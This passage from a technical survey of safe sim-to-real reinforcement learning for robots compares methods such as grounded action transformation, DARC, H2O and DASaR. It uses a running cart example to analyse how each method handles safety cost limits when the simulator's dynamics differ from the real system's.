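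The margins $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ allow for the fact that an average over $n$ runs is only an estimate. If the variance of the next state is at most $v$, Chebyshev's inequality puts the probability of an error above $\delta_1$ at no more than $v/(n\delta_1^2)$. A similar step for $\delta_2$ gives a confidence of at least

$$1-\frac{v}{n\delta_1^2}-\frac{2v}{n\delta_2^2}$$

for each coordinate. Adding up the failure probabilities of all coordinates gives the confidence for the whole state.

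The main case study is a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. An earlier method that did not account for the simulator's randomness led to collisions in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new gap function led to none, with a stated confidence of 95.95%. In a second study, the controller had to keep a pendulum's angle and speed within limits. The earlier controller broke the speed limit, while the new one kept the average of 1,000 runs within it, with a stated confidence of 93.8%.

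The paper gives the margins for the TurtleBot's two position coordinates as 0.01. This appears to be a misprint, because the paper's failure probabilities match margins of 0.05. With margins of 0.01, the same formula would give an overall confidence of about 56%.

Another problem is that the proof applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and action at a time. The TurtleBot has 441 possible actions, and the allowed failure probability for $\delta_1$ alone is 0.0028 in each position coordinate. The sum over all actions in a single state already exceeds 1, so the proof gives no joint guarantee, and 95.95% is not the probability that a run avoids every obstacle. Chebyshev's inequality is usually pessimistic, so a sharper one might help.

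The bound is also very wide. It allows an error of about 0.112 per step in each position coordinate, although the robot moves at most 0.01 per step in the mathematical model. The paper does not detail how the controller handles such a large possible error. The 1,000 collision-free runs are therefore better evidence for this controller than the theorem.

The main limitation of $g_i$ for safety is that it concerns only the average next state. Suppose the real cart receives the action 0.8 with a wall 0.45 ahead. It moves by 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, so it hits the wall half the time. A model that always predicts 0.4 has the correct average, so a gap function of zero would be valid. But if each collision costs 1, the model predicts a cost of 0 for this step when the expected cost is 0.5. A small gap in averages also does not imply a small Wasserstein distance, so engineers can't use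 $g_i$ in the bounds on the cost value without further assumptions.

Sangeerth and colleagues plan to measure the gap with real data in future work. On hardware, their procedure would require placing the robot in every grid state, including some right next to obstacles, and repeating every action many times.

### Changing the action inside the simulator

Engineers cannot change the physics of some simulators. Grounded action transformation (GAT), which Hanna and Stone introduced in 2017, instead changes the actions that go into the simulator. It uses two models. A forward dynamics model, trained on real data, predicts the next state on the real system. An inverse dynamics model, trained on simulated data, gives the action that would produce this next state in the simulator.

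If the policy chooses the action 0.8, the forward model predicts that the real cart would move by 0.4. The inverse model then finds that the simulated cart needs the action 0.4 to move that far. The simulator receives 0.4, and the policy experiences the movement that 0.8 would have caused in reality. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) writes the transformation as

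$$g(s,a)=f^{-1}_{\text{sim}}\big(s,\,f_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big).$$

Engineers run the current policy on the real system, train the two models, and then retrain the policy in the modified simulator. They can repeat the cycle with the new policy. According to Desai and colleagues, GAT produced one of the fastest known walks for the Nao, a small humanoid robot.

The method works only if some simulated action can reproduce the real next state. If a side wind pushes the real cart against its rail, no action along the rail can reproduce the push. GAT's forward model is also deterministic, so it would predict a movement of 0.4 for the cart near the wall and miss the collisions. The 2020 paper extends the method to systems with randomness.

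When a safety cost depends on the action, such as a count of steps with excessive torque, engineers must calculate it from the policy's original action. In this example, that is the 0.8 the real motor would receive. Using the 0.4 sent to the simulated motor would underestimate the cost. Some methods correct the recorded reward and cost directly (relabelling) without changing the simulated movement.

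Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found that GAT was not robust when the policy was a complex function such as a neural network. They replaced its separately trained models with a single transformation learned by reinforcement learning. In a related method, generative adversarial reinforced action transformation (GARAT), Desai and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real transitions from those of the modified simulator. The action transformation earns a higher reward when the classifier rates its transitions as more likely to be real, and training alternates between the two.

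The GARAT experiments all transferred policies from one simulator to another, with changes such as a heavier pendulum or doubled gravity on a four-legged robot. In most tasks, GARAT needed only a few thousand transitions from the second simulator to match a policy trained there directly on a million. For the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, engineers had carefully matched the second simulator to the real machine. On this task, GARAT reached over 80% of the best performance with 1,000 transitions, while GAT reached at most 50% with 10,000.

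These results concern only reward, with no cost limit. GARAT's theory also assumes that some action transformation can reproduce the target dynamics perfectly, and its classifier only compares transitions that the current policy produces. The method can therefore improve the average fit considerably without bounding the cost of the next policy. Later work still builds on the original GAT, and *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) adapts it to traffic signals.

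### Changing the action on the robot

Engineers can also leave both the simulator and the policy unchanged and correct the action on the real system. Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, ask the policy for an action and use the simulator to predict the next state it expects. A neural network $\phi$, trained on real data, then chooses the action that should take the real system to that state:

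$$a_{\text{real}}=\phi\big(s,\hat f(s,\pi(s))\big).$$

The network also receives recent observations and actions so it can account for effects the sensors do not measure, such as play in the gears. In the cart example, the policy again chooses 0.8 and the simulator predicts a movement of 0.8. The real cart moves half as far as commanded, so $\phi$ sends it 1.6.

| | Policy's action | Action applied | Movement |
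|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Real cart without correction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Simulator with GAT | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Real cart with inverse dynamics | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If the correction is exact and the cost depends only on the states, the real system goes through the same states as the simulator and has the same cost. This is a stronger result than GAT offers for an unchanged policy, but the conditions are hard to meet. If the correction calls for a command of 1.6 and the motor accepts only up to 1, the cart moves by 0.5 and the next state doesn't match the simulator's. If the safety cost also penalizes high torque, the correction may cause a violation.

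The two methods also need different data. Suppose a safe controller never sent the real cart an action above 1. The recordings show what an action of 0.8 does, which is all GAT needs for this action. But they contain no movement longer than 0.5, so $\phi$ has to extrapolate to find the action that would produce a movement of 0.8.

Christiano and colleagues mostly tested their method by transferring policies between two simulators that differed in gravity or motor noise. In the noise experiments, they counted how many samples the inverse model needed to reach three-quarters of the original policy's performance. With no added noise and recent history as an input, it needed about 24,000 for a hopping robot and 16,000 for a humanoid. Learning from scratch took about one million samples for the hopping robot and 70 million for the humanoid, although the inverse model had the advantage of starting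 with a competent policy.

In their small hardware test, a Fetch robot swung its arm back and forth while a bungee cord pulled on it. Over ten trials, the average distance from the simulated path was 3.72% with the learned correction and 4.49% with a standard feedback controller. The researchers did not measure collisions or any other safety cost. To collect training data, they added noise to the actions, and in the simulated tests they also interrupted movements at random points to try a random action, which can be dangerous on hardware.

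Ng and Chen later trained a single policy to output both actions, one for the simulator and one for the real system. To move the cart by 0.4, the policy should learn to output 0.4 for the simulator and 0.8 for the real cart. The policy learns from a fixed set of real recordings, so it avoids risky trials during training but is limited by what the recordings cover.

### Fitting the simulator where a policy could exploit it

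A simulator with limited capacity can't be accurate everywhere. Dann and colleagues propose to make it accurate where errors would change a policy's value. Their objective is to choose the simulator $\hat p$ that minimises the largest value error over all policies in a set $\Pi$:

$$\min_{\hat p}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\big|J_{p^\star}(\pi)-J_{\hat p}(\pi)\big|.$$

One example is a room in which a television shows static. A simulator trained to predict everything would use capacity to model the static. A simulator that leaves the static out predicts the room badly but gives every policy the correct reward value.

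The same example shows the danger of using reward alone. If the task is to deliver a parcel quickly, the robot's motor temperature may not affect the reward until a motor fails. A simulator without motor temperature could satisfy the objective perfectly and still be useless for checking a limit on overheating. For safe transfer, the objective would also have to include the error in the cost value $C$.

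Finding the policy with the largest value error is difficult, so Dann and colleagues solve a simpler problem. They train a critic, a neural network that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states. A data-collecting policy receives this distance as its reward, so it learns to visit states where the simulator is wrong. They retrain the simulator on the new data and repeat the cycle. They prove that the largest value error is at most $\gamma L$ times the highest total reward a data-collecting policy can achieve.

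They first tested this on a task in which a point had to cross a wall through a narrow, windy gap. Randomly collected data rarely covered the gap, but the critic identified it, and later rounds of data collection concentrated there. They then compared the method with ordinary training on five simulated control tasks. The original training data under-represented sensitive states, such as those with ground contact or joints near their limits. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error.

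| Task | All states, ordinary training | All states, new method | Sensitive states, ordinary training | Sensitive states, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Reacher | 0.108 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.100 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| Swimmer | 0.282 | 0.184 | 0.383 | 0.205 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The pendulum result is the most informative for safety. The new simulator has a larger average error than the old one but less than half the error in the sensitive states, so engineers who judged it by average fit would have rejected it.

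In another experiment, the researchers trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. On four tasks, these policies came close to the best possible reward in the target system. Policies from a conventionally trained simulator did badly on three of the four. Part of the difference arose because the conventional method collected its data with a policy that sought reward instead of errors.

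The target systems were all simulators, and data collection for the policy experiment took a million steps in each. On a physical robot running at 50 steps a second, that would mean more than five hours under a policy designed to find badly modelled situations. On a walking robot, many of those situations would be falls. A safe version would need a cost limit on data collection too, and might then miss some of the simulator's worst errors.

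This method comes closest to bounding the safety cost, since its theory applies once cost replaces reward. But the bound still depends on $\kappa$, $L$ and the real mismatch, all of which engineers would have to estimate.

### Keeping the simulator synchronised with the robot

*Real-is-Sim* (Abou-Chakra, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps the simulator running while the robot works. The policy controls only a simulated robot, and the real one follows its joint positions. The system compares camera images of the real objects with rendered images of the simulation 60 times a second. It then applies artificial forces that push the simulated objects towards their real positions.

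A policy action of 0.8 would move the simulated cart by 0.8, and a position controller would drive the real cart to the same place. The controller would use feedback to get there instead of predicting the required action with an inverse dynamics model. Both methods are subject to the same motor limits.

The researchers tested the system on a robot arm that had to push a T-shaped block to a target. They ran 60 real trials for each of four versions of a policy, saved at different stages of training. The versions ranked in the same order in the simulator without camera corrections as in the real trials, though the success rates could differ. A simulated trial counted as a success if the policy's own estimate of its progress exceeded 0.9. This measure may be good enough for choosing between versions, but a safety test should measure violations independently of the policy.

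A policy trained on 30 demonstrations with the real robot succeeded about 57% of the time. The researchers then ran it in simulation, found states where it got stuck and added 30 simulated demonstrations that started from those states. The success rate rose to 80%, about the same as with 60 real demonstrations. This is a safe way to practise recovering from failures, provided the simulator reproduces the failures correctly.

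Synchronisation corrects the simulator's current state but leaves its dynamics unchanged. If the simulated block has too little friction, corrections from the cameras can keep returning it to the right place, but the simulator will still predict that the next push sends it too far. The estimate of future cost can therefore be wrong even when the simulated and real states match at every moment. Abou-Chakra and colleagues suggest estimating friction and mass during operation as future work.

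The correction can also fail when objects are hidden from the cameras for long or when the images conflict with the simulated physics. Such conflicts occurred more often with a policy trained only on simulated demonstrations. This policy moved the arm too close to the block, which caused collisions in the simulator that did not happen in reality, and the camera corrections could not make the simulator match reality again. A cost that counts collisions would therefore have been wrong in the simulator when these false collisions occurred.

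The real robot always follows the simulated one with a slight delay, so a monitor could stop the real robot when the simulated arm hits something. Abou-Chakra and colleagues note that the delay provides a short preview of future states, but they do not build a monitor that uses it. Such a monitor would miss any real collision that does not occur in the simulator.

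## Correcting reward, cost and value estimates from simulated data

Engineers can also leave the simulator's dynamics unchanged and correct what the policy learns from them. Each simulated step supplies a reward, a cost and a value estimate, and all three can be wrong for the real system. Most methods give less credit to steps the real system would probably not take. This keeps the policy from exploiting the simulator's errors, but it can also remove safe behaviour from the training data. Relabelling instead replaces a simulated step's reward and cost with those the same movement would produce on the real system.

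### Penalising steps that are unlikely in reality

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers (DARC). It adds a correction to the reward of each simulated step:

$$\Delta r(s,a,s')=\log p^\star(s'\mid s,a)-\log \hat p(s'\mid s,a).$$

The correction is zero for a step that is equally likely in both systems and strongly negative for a step that is common in the simulator but rare in the real system.

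The formula comes from comparing whole runs. Eysenbach and colleagues define an ideal distribution in which the probability of a run is proportional to its probability under the real dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. They then train the policy so that its simulated runs match this distribution as closely as possible. Their measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions. The probabilities of the starting states cancel, so the policy has to maximise

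$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+\Delta r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

where the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is a bonus for keeping the actions varied.

Since $p^\star$ is unknown, DARC estimates the ratio with two classifiers that estimate the probability that a step is real rather than simulated. The first receives $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and the second receives only $s$ and $a$. The correction is the log-odds of "real" from the first minus the log-odds from the second. Suppose the first classifier gives a step a 20% chance of being real. If the second gives 50%, the correction is $\log(0.2/0.8)-\log(0.5/0.5)=-1.39$. If the second also gives 20%, the correction is zero, because $s$ and $a$ alone explain why the step looked simulated. DARC did considerably worse without the second classifier.

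All the tests were sim-to-sim. In three, the target robot had a disabled joint that worked in the training simulator, and in the fourth, the target contained an extra obstacle. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat a policy trained directly on the target system, using one-fifth to one-tenth as much experience from that system. Eysenbach and colleagues also trained a simulated arm without applying the correction for the first 100,000 steps. The average correction fell steadily over those steps, which suggests that the policy was learning to use the joint that would not work in the target. After they began applying the correction, its average rose back to zero by about a million steps.

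Their guarantee assumes that the best policy for the real system would also earn nearly as much in the simulator. This assumption fails for the cart from the previous section, which moves by $a$ in the simulator and $0.5a$ in reality. A policy that correctly sends 1.6 to move the real cart by 0.8 would overshoot in the simulator.

DARC also penalises most of the cart's useful actions. If both carts have random position errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average correction for an action $a$ is

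$$-\frac{(0.5a)^2}{2\times0.1^2}=-12.5\,a^2.$$

That is −0.5 for an action of 0.2 and −8 for an action of 0.8. The policy therefore learns to move the cart gently, even though the real cart can make the larger movements if it receives larger commands.

### A penalty on reward does not enforce a cost limit

For the robot that falls with probability 0.01 per step in the simulator and 0.02 in reality, DARC gives a simulated fall a correction of $\log 2=+0.69$, a bonus, because falls are more likely in reality. Staying upright receives about −0.01, and the average over simulated steps is −0.0031. If the real robot fell only half as often as the simulated one, the average would be −0.0019, so DARC also penalises a policy whose danger the simulator overestimates. The simulated cost value stays at 0.497 in both cases, under the limit of 0.6.

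Eysenbach and colleagues report one experiment in which DARC produced safer behaviour. A simulated humanoid received no task reward. Every run lasted 300 steps in the training simulator, but a run in the target system ended as soon as the robot fell. DARC trained the robot to stay standing for nearly the whole run, whereas it fell immediately under policies trained without the correction.

This worked because a fall had different consequences in the two systems, so the classifiers could detect the difference. If both systems had ended the run after a fall, or neither had, the correction would have been zero and the reward would not have favored staying upright. DARC collects target data by running its current policy in the target system, about one step for every ten simulated steps, so on hardware the robot would have to fall before the classifiers could learn about falls.

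### Lowering values where the gap is large

Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *When to Trust Your Simulator*, use a fixed set of real recordings, so the new policy does not run on the real system during training. Their method, H2O, corrects the action value $Q(s,a)$, the reward value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. It measures the dynamics gap at each simulated state-action pair and turns the gaps into shares that add up to 1:

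$$u(s,a)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,p^\star(\cdot\mid s,a)\big),\qquad \omega(s,a)=\frac{u(s,a)}{\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}u(\tilde s,\tilde a)}.$$

Two classifiers like DARC's supply the ratio of the dynamics. H2O then fits $Q$ by minimising

$$\beta\Big(\log\sum_{s,a}\omega(s,a)\,e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)+\text{prediction error}.$$

The part in brackets pushes $Q$ down where the simulator is wrong and up where real recordings exist, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Niu and colleagues show that this is roughly the same as changing the reward at each pair by

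$$-\beta\,\frac{\omega-d_{\text{data}}}{d_{\text{data}}+\hat d_\pi},$$

where $d_{\text{data}}$ and $\hat d_\pi$ are the pair's shares of the real recordings and of the simulated steps. If a pair has 3% of the total gap and 1% of each kind of data, its reward drops by $\beta$. If it has only 0.5% of the gap, its reward rises by $0.25\beta$.

H2O also corrects the prediction error. Learning fits $Q(s,a)$ to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, but in simulated data the next state comes from the wrong dynamics. H2O therefore weights each simulated step by $p^\star(s'\mid s,a)/\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$. For the falling robot, simulated falls would get a weight of 2 and the other steps about 0.99. This makes the weighted chance of a fall 0.02, so applying the weights to costs would give the real cost value of 0.664.

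This is the most direct correction of a cost value among these methods, but it requires the simulator to produce the real outcome at least sometimes. If the cart has no random errors, an action of 0.8 always moves it by 0.8 in the simulator and never by 0.4. The weight is then zero, so the step does not update $Q$. When the dynamics differ a lot but overlap, a few rare steps receive very large weights. Eysenbach and colleagues found such weighting numerically unstable and got poor results with it, which is why DARC uses the logarithm.

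Niu and colleagues tested H2O on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The unaltered simulator stood in for the real system, and the training simulator had double gravity, 30% of the normal friction or noisy joints. The table shows the average return with double gravity for three sets of recordings: runs by a mediocre policy, the data from that policy's training, and a mixture of mediocre and expert runs.

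| Recordings | Simulator only | Recordings only | DARC | DARC plus recordings | H2O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre policy | 4,513 | 6,066 | 5,011 | 5,706 | 7,085 |
| Its training data | 4,513 | 5,774 | 5,105 | 4,958 | 6,813 |
| Mediocre and expert | 4,513 | 3,748 | 4,759 | 72 | 4,707 |

Niu and colleagues write that H2O did best in almost all tasks. Across all three alterations, it had the highest average in six of nine tests. DARC had the highest in the three that used the expert mixture, two of them narrowly. Combining real and simulated steps in training without H2O's corrections could also ruin the policy, as the score of 72 shows. The team also tested H2O on a real wheel-legged robot, using 100,000 steps recorded under human control, and reports that it outperformed the alternatives. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning with Biased Offline Data and Imperfect Simulators* (2024)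 later tested H2O alongside a method that learns an additive correction to the simulator's next state.

None of these tests had a cost limit, and H2O's value penalty needs changes before it can enforce one. Applied unchanged to the cost value, the penalty would lower the estimated danger where the simulator is least reliable. Reversing its sign fixes this but creates a smaller problem in regions with plenty of recorded data. H2O overestimates $Q$ there to encourage exploration, so the reversed penalty would underestimate cost by up to $\beta$ at every step. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this could lower the cost value by as much as 1. A safe version should keep only the part of the penalty that raises the cost estimate.

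The shares $\omega$ also do not measure the size of the mismatch. If every gap $u$ were 100 times larger, $\omega$ and the penalty would be the same. Engineers can use $\omega$ to find the worst regions of the simulator, but not to set the margin that the cost limit needs.

### Keeping steps that lead to equally good states

A large difference in the next state can be harmless, as the exact version of the simulation lemma showed. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, build a method on this. They prove that a policy's real reward value is at least

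$$J_{\hat p}(\pi)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\hat d_\pi}\big[\,|\Delta(s,a)|\,\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the same difference as in the lemma, but in expected future reward instead of cost.

The filter first trains several forward dynamics models on a small amount of real data. For each simulated state and action, every model predicts the next state in the real system, and a learned value function scores each prediction. The filter fits a normal distribution to these scores and computes the likelihood of the simulated next state's value under it. It keeps the 25% of simulated steps with the highest likelihood, and ordinary reinforcement learning then trains on these and the real steps.

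Xu and colleagues illustrate the advantage in a grid world whose walls differ between the two systems. DARC got stuck in a room because it penalized the moves needed to leave. The value-based filter kept those moves because the next states, though different in the two systems, had similar values, and its policy reached the goal. Xu and colleagues also report better results than earlier methods on simulated robots with altered joints or body shapes.

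For safety, the filter would also have to compare cost values, because two next states can be equally close to the goal while only one is beside a drop. The filter also keeps a quarter of the steps no matter how many of them match reality.

Uncertainty can also make a bad step look acceptable. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a simulated value that differs from their mean by 2 is five standard deviations away, and the filter almost certainly rejects the step. If the standard deviation is 2 because the models are more uncertain, the same difference is only one standard deviation, and the step may pass. The filter therefore becomes more lenient as uncertainty grows, when a safety filter should become stricter.

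### When no trusted step is safe

*Dynamics Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to methods that distrust simulated steps. Such methods usually assume that the same action should lead to the same next state in both systems, and they learn mainly from the region where this holds, which the paper calls the trust region. If the simulator is poor, this region is small and may contain no safe behaviour. The resulting policy can then be dangerous even though every step it learned from was accurate.

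Suppose the cart stands on a slope and slides 0.3 per step towards a drop in both systems. An action still moves it by $a$ in the simulator and $0.5a$ in reality. A filter that allows a difference of at most 0.1 between the next states keeps only actions between −0.2 and 0.2. Even with an action of −0.2, the real cart slides 0.2 per step, so it reaches the drop whichever allowed actions it takes. An action of −0.6 would hold the real cart in place, and −0.3 would hold the simulated one, but the filter excludes both.

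DARC's softer penalty would not solve this. With a large enough reward for staying on the rail, the policy would learn to send −0.3 despite the penalty, which holds the simulated cart still. On the real cart, the same action counters only half of the slide, so the cart would move 0.15 towards the drop per step.

Xue and colleagues also prove that the performance gap of methods built on the same-action assumption has no upper bound. Their own method, DASaR, drops this assumption and counts a simulated step as useful if some real action, even a different one, leads to the same next state. For the cart on the slope, the simulated step that stays in place is useful because the real cart can reproduce it by doubling the action.

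### Relabelling the reward and the cost

DASaR uses an inverse dynamics model to relabel the reward and cost of simulated steps, so that the estimated values in the simulator and the real system agree. It also raises cost estimates that are uncertain. The equations below are reconstructed from the paper's abstract, and the published algorithm may differ in detail.

Let $\phi(s,s')$ be the real action that an inverse dynamics model, trained on real recordings, gives for a simulated step from $s$ to $s'$. The relabelled reward and cost are

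$$\tilde r=r\big(s,\phi(s,s')\big),\qquad \tilde c=c\big(s,\phi(s,s')\big).$$

The cart is on level ground again. The reward is $-0.1a^2$, to discourage large commands, and the cost is 1 whenever $|a|$ exceeds 1. The real cart accepts actions up to 2.

| Simulated movement | Real action needed | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.016 | −0.064 | 0 | 0 |
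| 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.064 | −0.256 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 2.4, not available | −0.144 | none | 1 | none |

Relabelling can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the cart has to travel a distance of 8. In the original simulator, ten movements of 0.8 have a cost of 0. After relabelling, each has a cost of 1, for a cost value of about 9.6 with $\gamma=0.99$. The policy can avoid this by making 16 movements of 0.5, which each need a real action of exactly 1 and so have a cost of 0. Training in the simulator now leads to a policy that stays within the real motor's limit, even though the simulator's dynamics have not changed.

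Relabelling alone leaves the policy's action at 0.5, which would move the real cart only 0.25. The cart has to receive the real action, so either the same inverse model must convert the policy's action on the robot, as in the action correction from the previous section, or the policy must learn the real action directly. In this reconstruction, $\pi_{\text{real}}$ is the deployed policy, which applies the inverse model to each action of $\pi$.

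If the dynamics are deterministic and $\phi$ is exact, the real system under $\pi_{\text{real}}$ goes through the same states as the simulator under $\pi$. At each step, the real reward and cost equal the relabelled ones, because both use the action $\phi(s,s')$. The relabelled cost value of $\pi$ in the simulator therefore equals the real cost value of $\pi_{\text{real}}$.

Relabelling changes only costs that depend on the action, such as torque or energy use. A collision cost depends on where the robot is, so $\tilde c=c$. The accuracy of the simulated collision cost then depends entirely on whether the real robot reaches the same states.

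Xue and colleagues report experiments in several complex environments in which DASaR balanced reward against safety well across different dynamics gaps.

### When values agree across different dynamics

State regularized policy optimization (SRPO), a method from 2023, uses a related idea. Two systems can respond differently to actions and still have the same best sequence of states. A version of the lemma for deterministic systems is easy to derive. Let $R(s)$ be the set of next states that some action can reach from $s$, and suppose the reward depends only on $s$ and $s'$. The best achievable value then satisfies

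$$V(s)=\max_{s'\in R(s)}\big[r(s,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

The equation no longer contains actions, so if $R(s)$ is the same in both systems for every state, the best values and best paths are the same. This holds under a cost limit if the cost also depends only on $s$ and $s'$, because both systems then have the same paths with the same costs.

In the cart example, reward and cost depend on the action, so the lemma does not apply to the original simulator. Relabelling puts the problem in the required form because $r(s,\phi(s,s'))$ depends only on $s$ and $s'$. DASaR's relabelling and SRPO's comparison of states therefore both rely on the real system being able to make the simulated movements.

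The lemma applies only to the best policies. For example, a policy that sends 0.8 to both carts still has different values in the two systems. The lemma also fails when chance affects the outcome. The standing robot can stay upright or fall in both systems, so $R(s)$ is identical, but its cost value is 0.497 in one and 0.664 in the other. In random systems, the probabilities of the next states must match as well.

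According to *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025), imitating an expert's states becomes unreliable when a change in dynamics makes some of them unreachable. Its method, ASOR, imitates the expert only in states that can be reached under all the dynamics, and adds the result to the reward of an existing learning algorithm. The paper proves lower bounds on performance, and in its experiments, ASOR improves several methods for transferring policies between dynamics. ASOR handles accessibility better than SRPO, but it assumes a single fixed reward function and does not enforce a cost limit, so it does not replace DASaR for safety.

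### Movements the real system cannot make

The real cart moves at most 1 per step, so no real action can reproduce a simulated movement of 1.2. The inverse model will still return an action for it. If the model's output is limited to the motor's range, that action is 2, and the relabelled step has a reward of −0.4 and a cost of 1. These values are correct for the action 2, but the simulated cart has moved 0.2 further than the real cart can.

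Suppose a greasy patch lies between 0.9 and 1.1 ahead of the cart. The simulated cart jumps over the patch, but the real one lands in the middle of it. The policy's estimate of future cost, the cost value, starts from the far side of the patch, so it leaves out any cost of being in the grease. Relabelling has corrected the cost of the step itself but not the cost value.

A forward model can detect many such cases. Engineers feed it the action from the inverse model and compare its prediction with the simulated next state. In this example, it would predict a movement of 1.0, while the simulated movement is 1.2. When the two differ, engineers can discard the step or give it a high cost. Discarding is riskier because a value function trained without the step may still predict that the jump is safe, whereas a high cost makes the policy avoid it.

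Some movements that are impossible in one step are possible in several. *Offline Imitation Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* matches simulated states with an expert's states over a horizon of $H$ steps and then recovers the actions with an inverse model. The method needs only a few expert demonstrations and assumes that nearby states in the two systems partly correspond. The real cart could cover 1.2 in two movements of 0.6, each using an action of 1.2, for a total cost of 2 before discounting. Three movements of 0.4 would have zero cost. But the cart would also pass through states that the simulated one skipped, including the greasy patch, and a collision cost would have to include those states.

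### Errors in the inverse model

If the training data came from a safe controller that took only actions up to 1, the inverse model has to extrapolate to find the action for a movement of 0.8. A network whose output levels off near the largest action in its training data would return about 1 instead of 1.6. The relabelled cost could then be 0 when it should be 1, making the policy look safe in the region that the safe controller avoided.

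Several actions may also lead to the same next state. A cart pressed against a wall stays where it is whether the motor receives 0 or 1.8. If half of the recordings at the wall contain each action, an inverse model trained to minimise the squared error returns their average, 0.9. The relabelled cost is 0, while the recorded actions had an average cost of 0.5. The relabelled cost is still correct if the deployed cart also uses the inverse model, because it then sends 0.9 and the real cost is 0. If a separately trained policy sends 1.8 at the wall, the relabelled cost is wrong. The same inverse model should therefore relabel the data and convert the actions on the robot.

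Averaging can also produce an action that does not work. If a robot can reach the same hand position by bending its elbow either up or down, and the recorded state leaves out the elbow, the average of the two commands may put the hand somewhere else. Dead zones, where a motor does not respond to small commands, also cause ambiguity. The wheel-legged robot in the H2O experiments had them.

When movement is partly random, the inverse model can attribute the effect of chance to the action. Suppose a random push of +0.1 or −0.1 affects both carts, and the simulated action is 0.55. The right real action is 1.1, which has a cost of 1. But the simulated cart moves by either 0.45 or 0.65, so the inverse model infers an action of 0.9 or 1.3, and the average relabelled cost is only 0.5. For a simulated action of 0.45, the inferred actions are 0.7 and 1.1. The average relabelled cost is again 0.5, although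 the right real action of 0.9 has a cost of 0. Relabelling with the average simulated next state would avoid both errors in this example, where the push doesn't depend on the action.

A bound can combine the errors in the relabelled cost with those in the next state. Dann and colleagues extend their analysis to a simulator whose rewards and dynamics are both learned, and they add the two errors at each step. The same argument for costs gives

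$$\big|C_{p^\star}(\pi_{\text{real}})-\tilde C_{\hat p}(\pi)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|c-\tilde c|+\gamma L\,D_W\,\big].$$

Here $\tilde C_{\hat p}$ is the relabelled cost value, $L$ limits how fast the cost value changes with the state, and $D_W$ compares the simulated next state with the real one after the action is converted. The average is over the steps the policy takes. Both terms are zero when a deterministic system is relabelled exactly. If the next states are right but the relabelled cost is wrong by 1 at 2% of steps, the cost value can be off by 2 when $\gamma=0.99$. An error of that size matters when the limit is 5, but calculating it requires the real costs of the new movements.

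### Raising an underestimated cost value

Even with correctly relabelled steps, a learned cost value tends to be too low. Training favours actions whose cost the network underestimates, just as it favours policies whose cost the simulator underestimates. The error also spreads, because the network learns the cost value of each state partly from its own estimate for the next one. If it underestimates the danger beside the drop, it will soon do the same for the states that lead there. Ordinary reinforcement learning similarly tends to overestimate the value of reward.

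DASaR counters the underestimation with pessimism. It estimates the uncertainty of the cost value and uses it to make the estimate more conservative. A common way to do this is to train several networks with different starting weights and use

$$Q_C^{+}(s,a)=\text{mean}_i\,Q_{C,i}(s,a)+\lambda\,\text{std}_i\,Q_{C,i}(s,a),$$

where $Q_{C,i}$ is the cost estimate of network $i$. If three networks estimate 3, 4 and 5, their mean of 4 meets a limit of 5. Their standard deviation is about 0.82, so with $\lambda=2$ the pessimistic estimate is 5.6 and the action fails.

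*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same principle to policies trained inside a learned model. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost where the model is uncertain and adapts the size of the penalty during training to balance reward against cost. The method of As and colleagues also raises the cost, but bases the increase on how much randomized simulators disagree about the next state rather than on real data.

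Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because the policy may still exceed the limit if it is too small, and no policy appears safe if it is too large. With too large a value, the cart on the slope could lose its only safe behaviour again, this time because the estimated cost of holding still is too high. A standard deviation among networks is not a confidence interval, so $\lambda=2$ does not mean that the real cost stays below the estimate 95% of the time.

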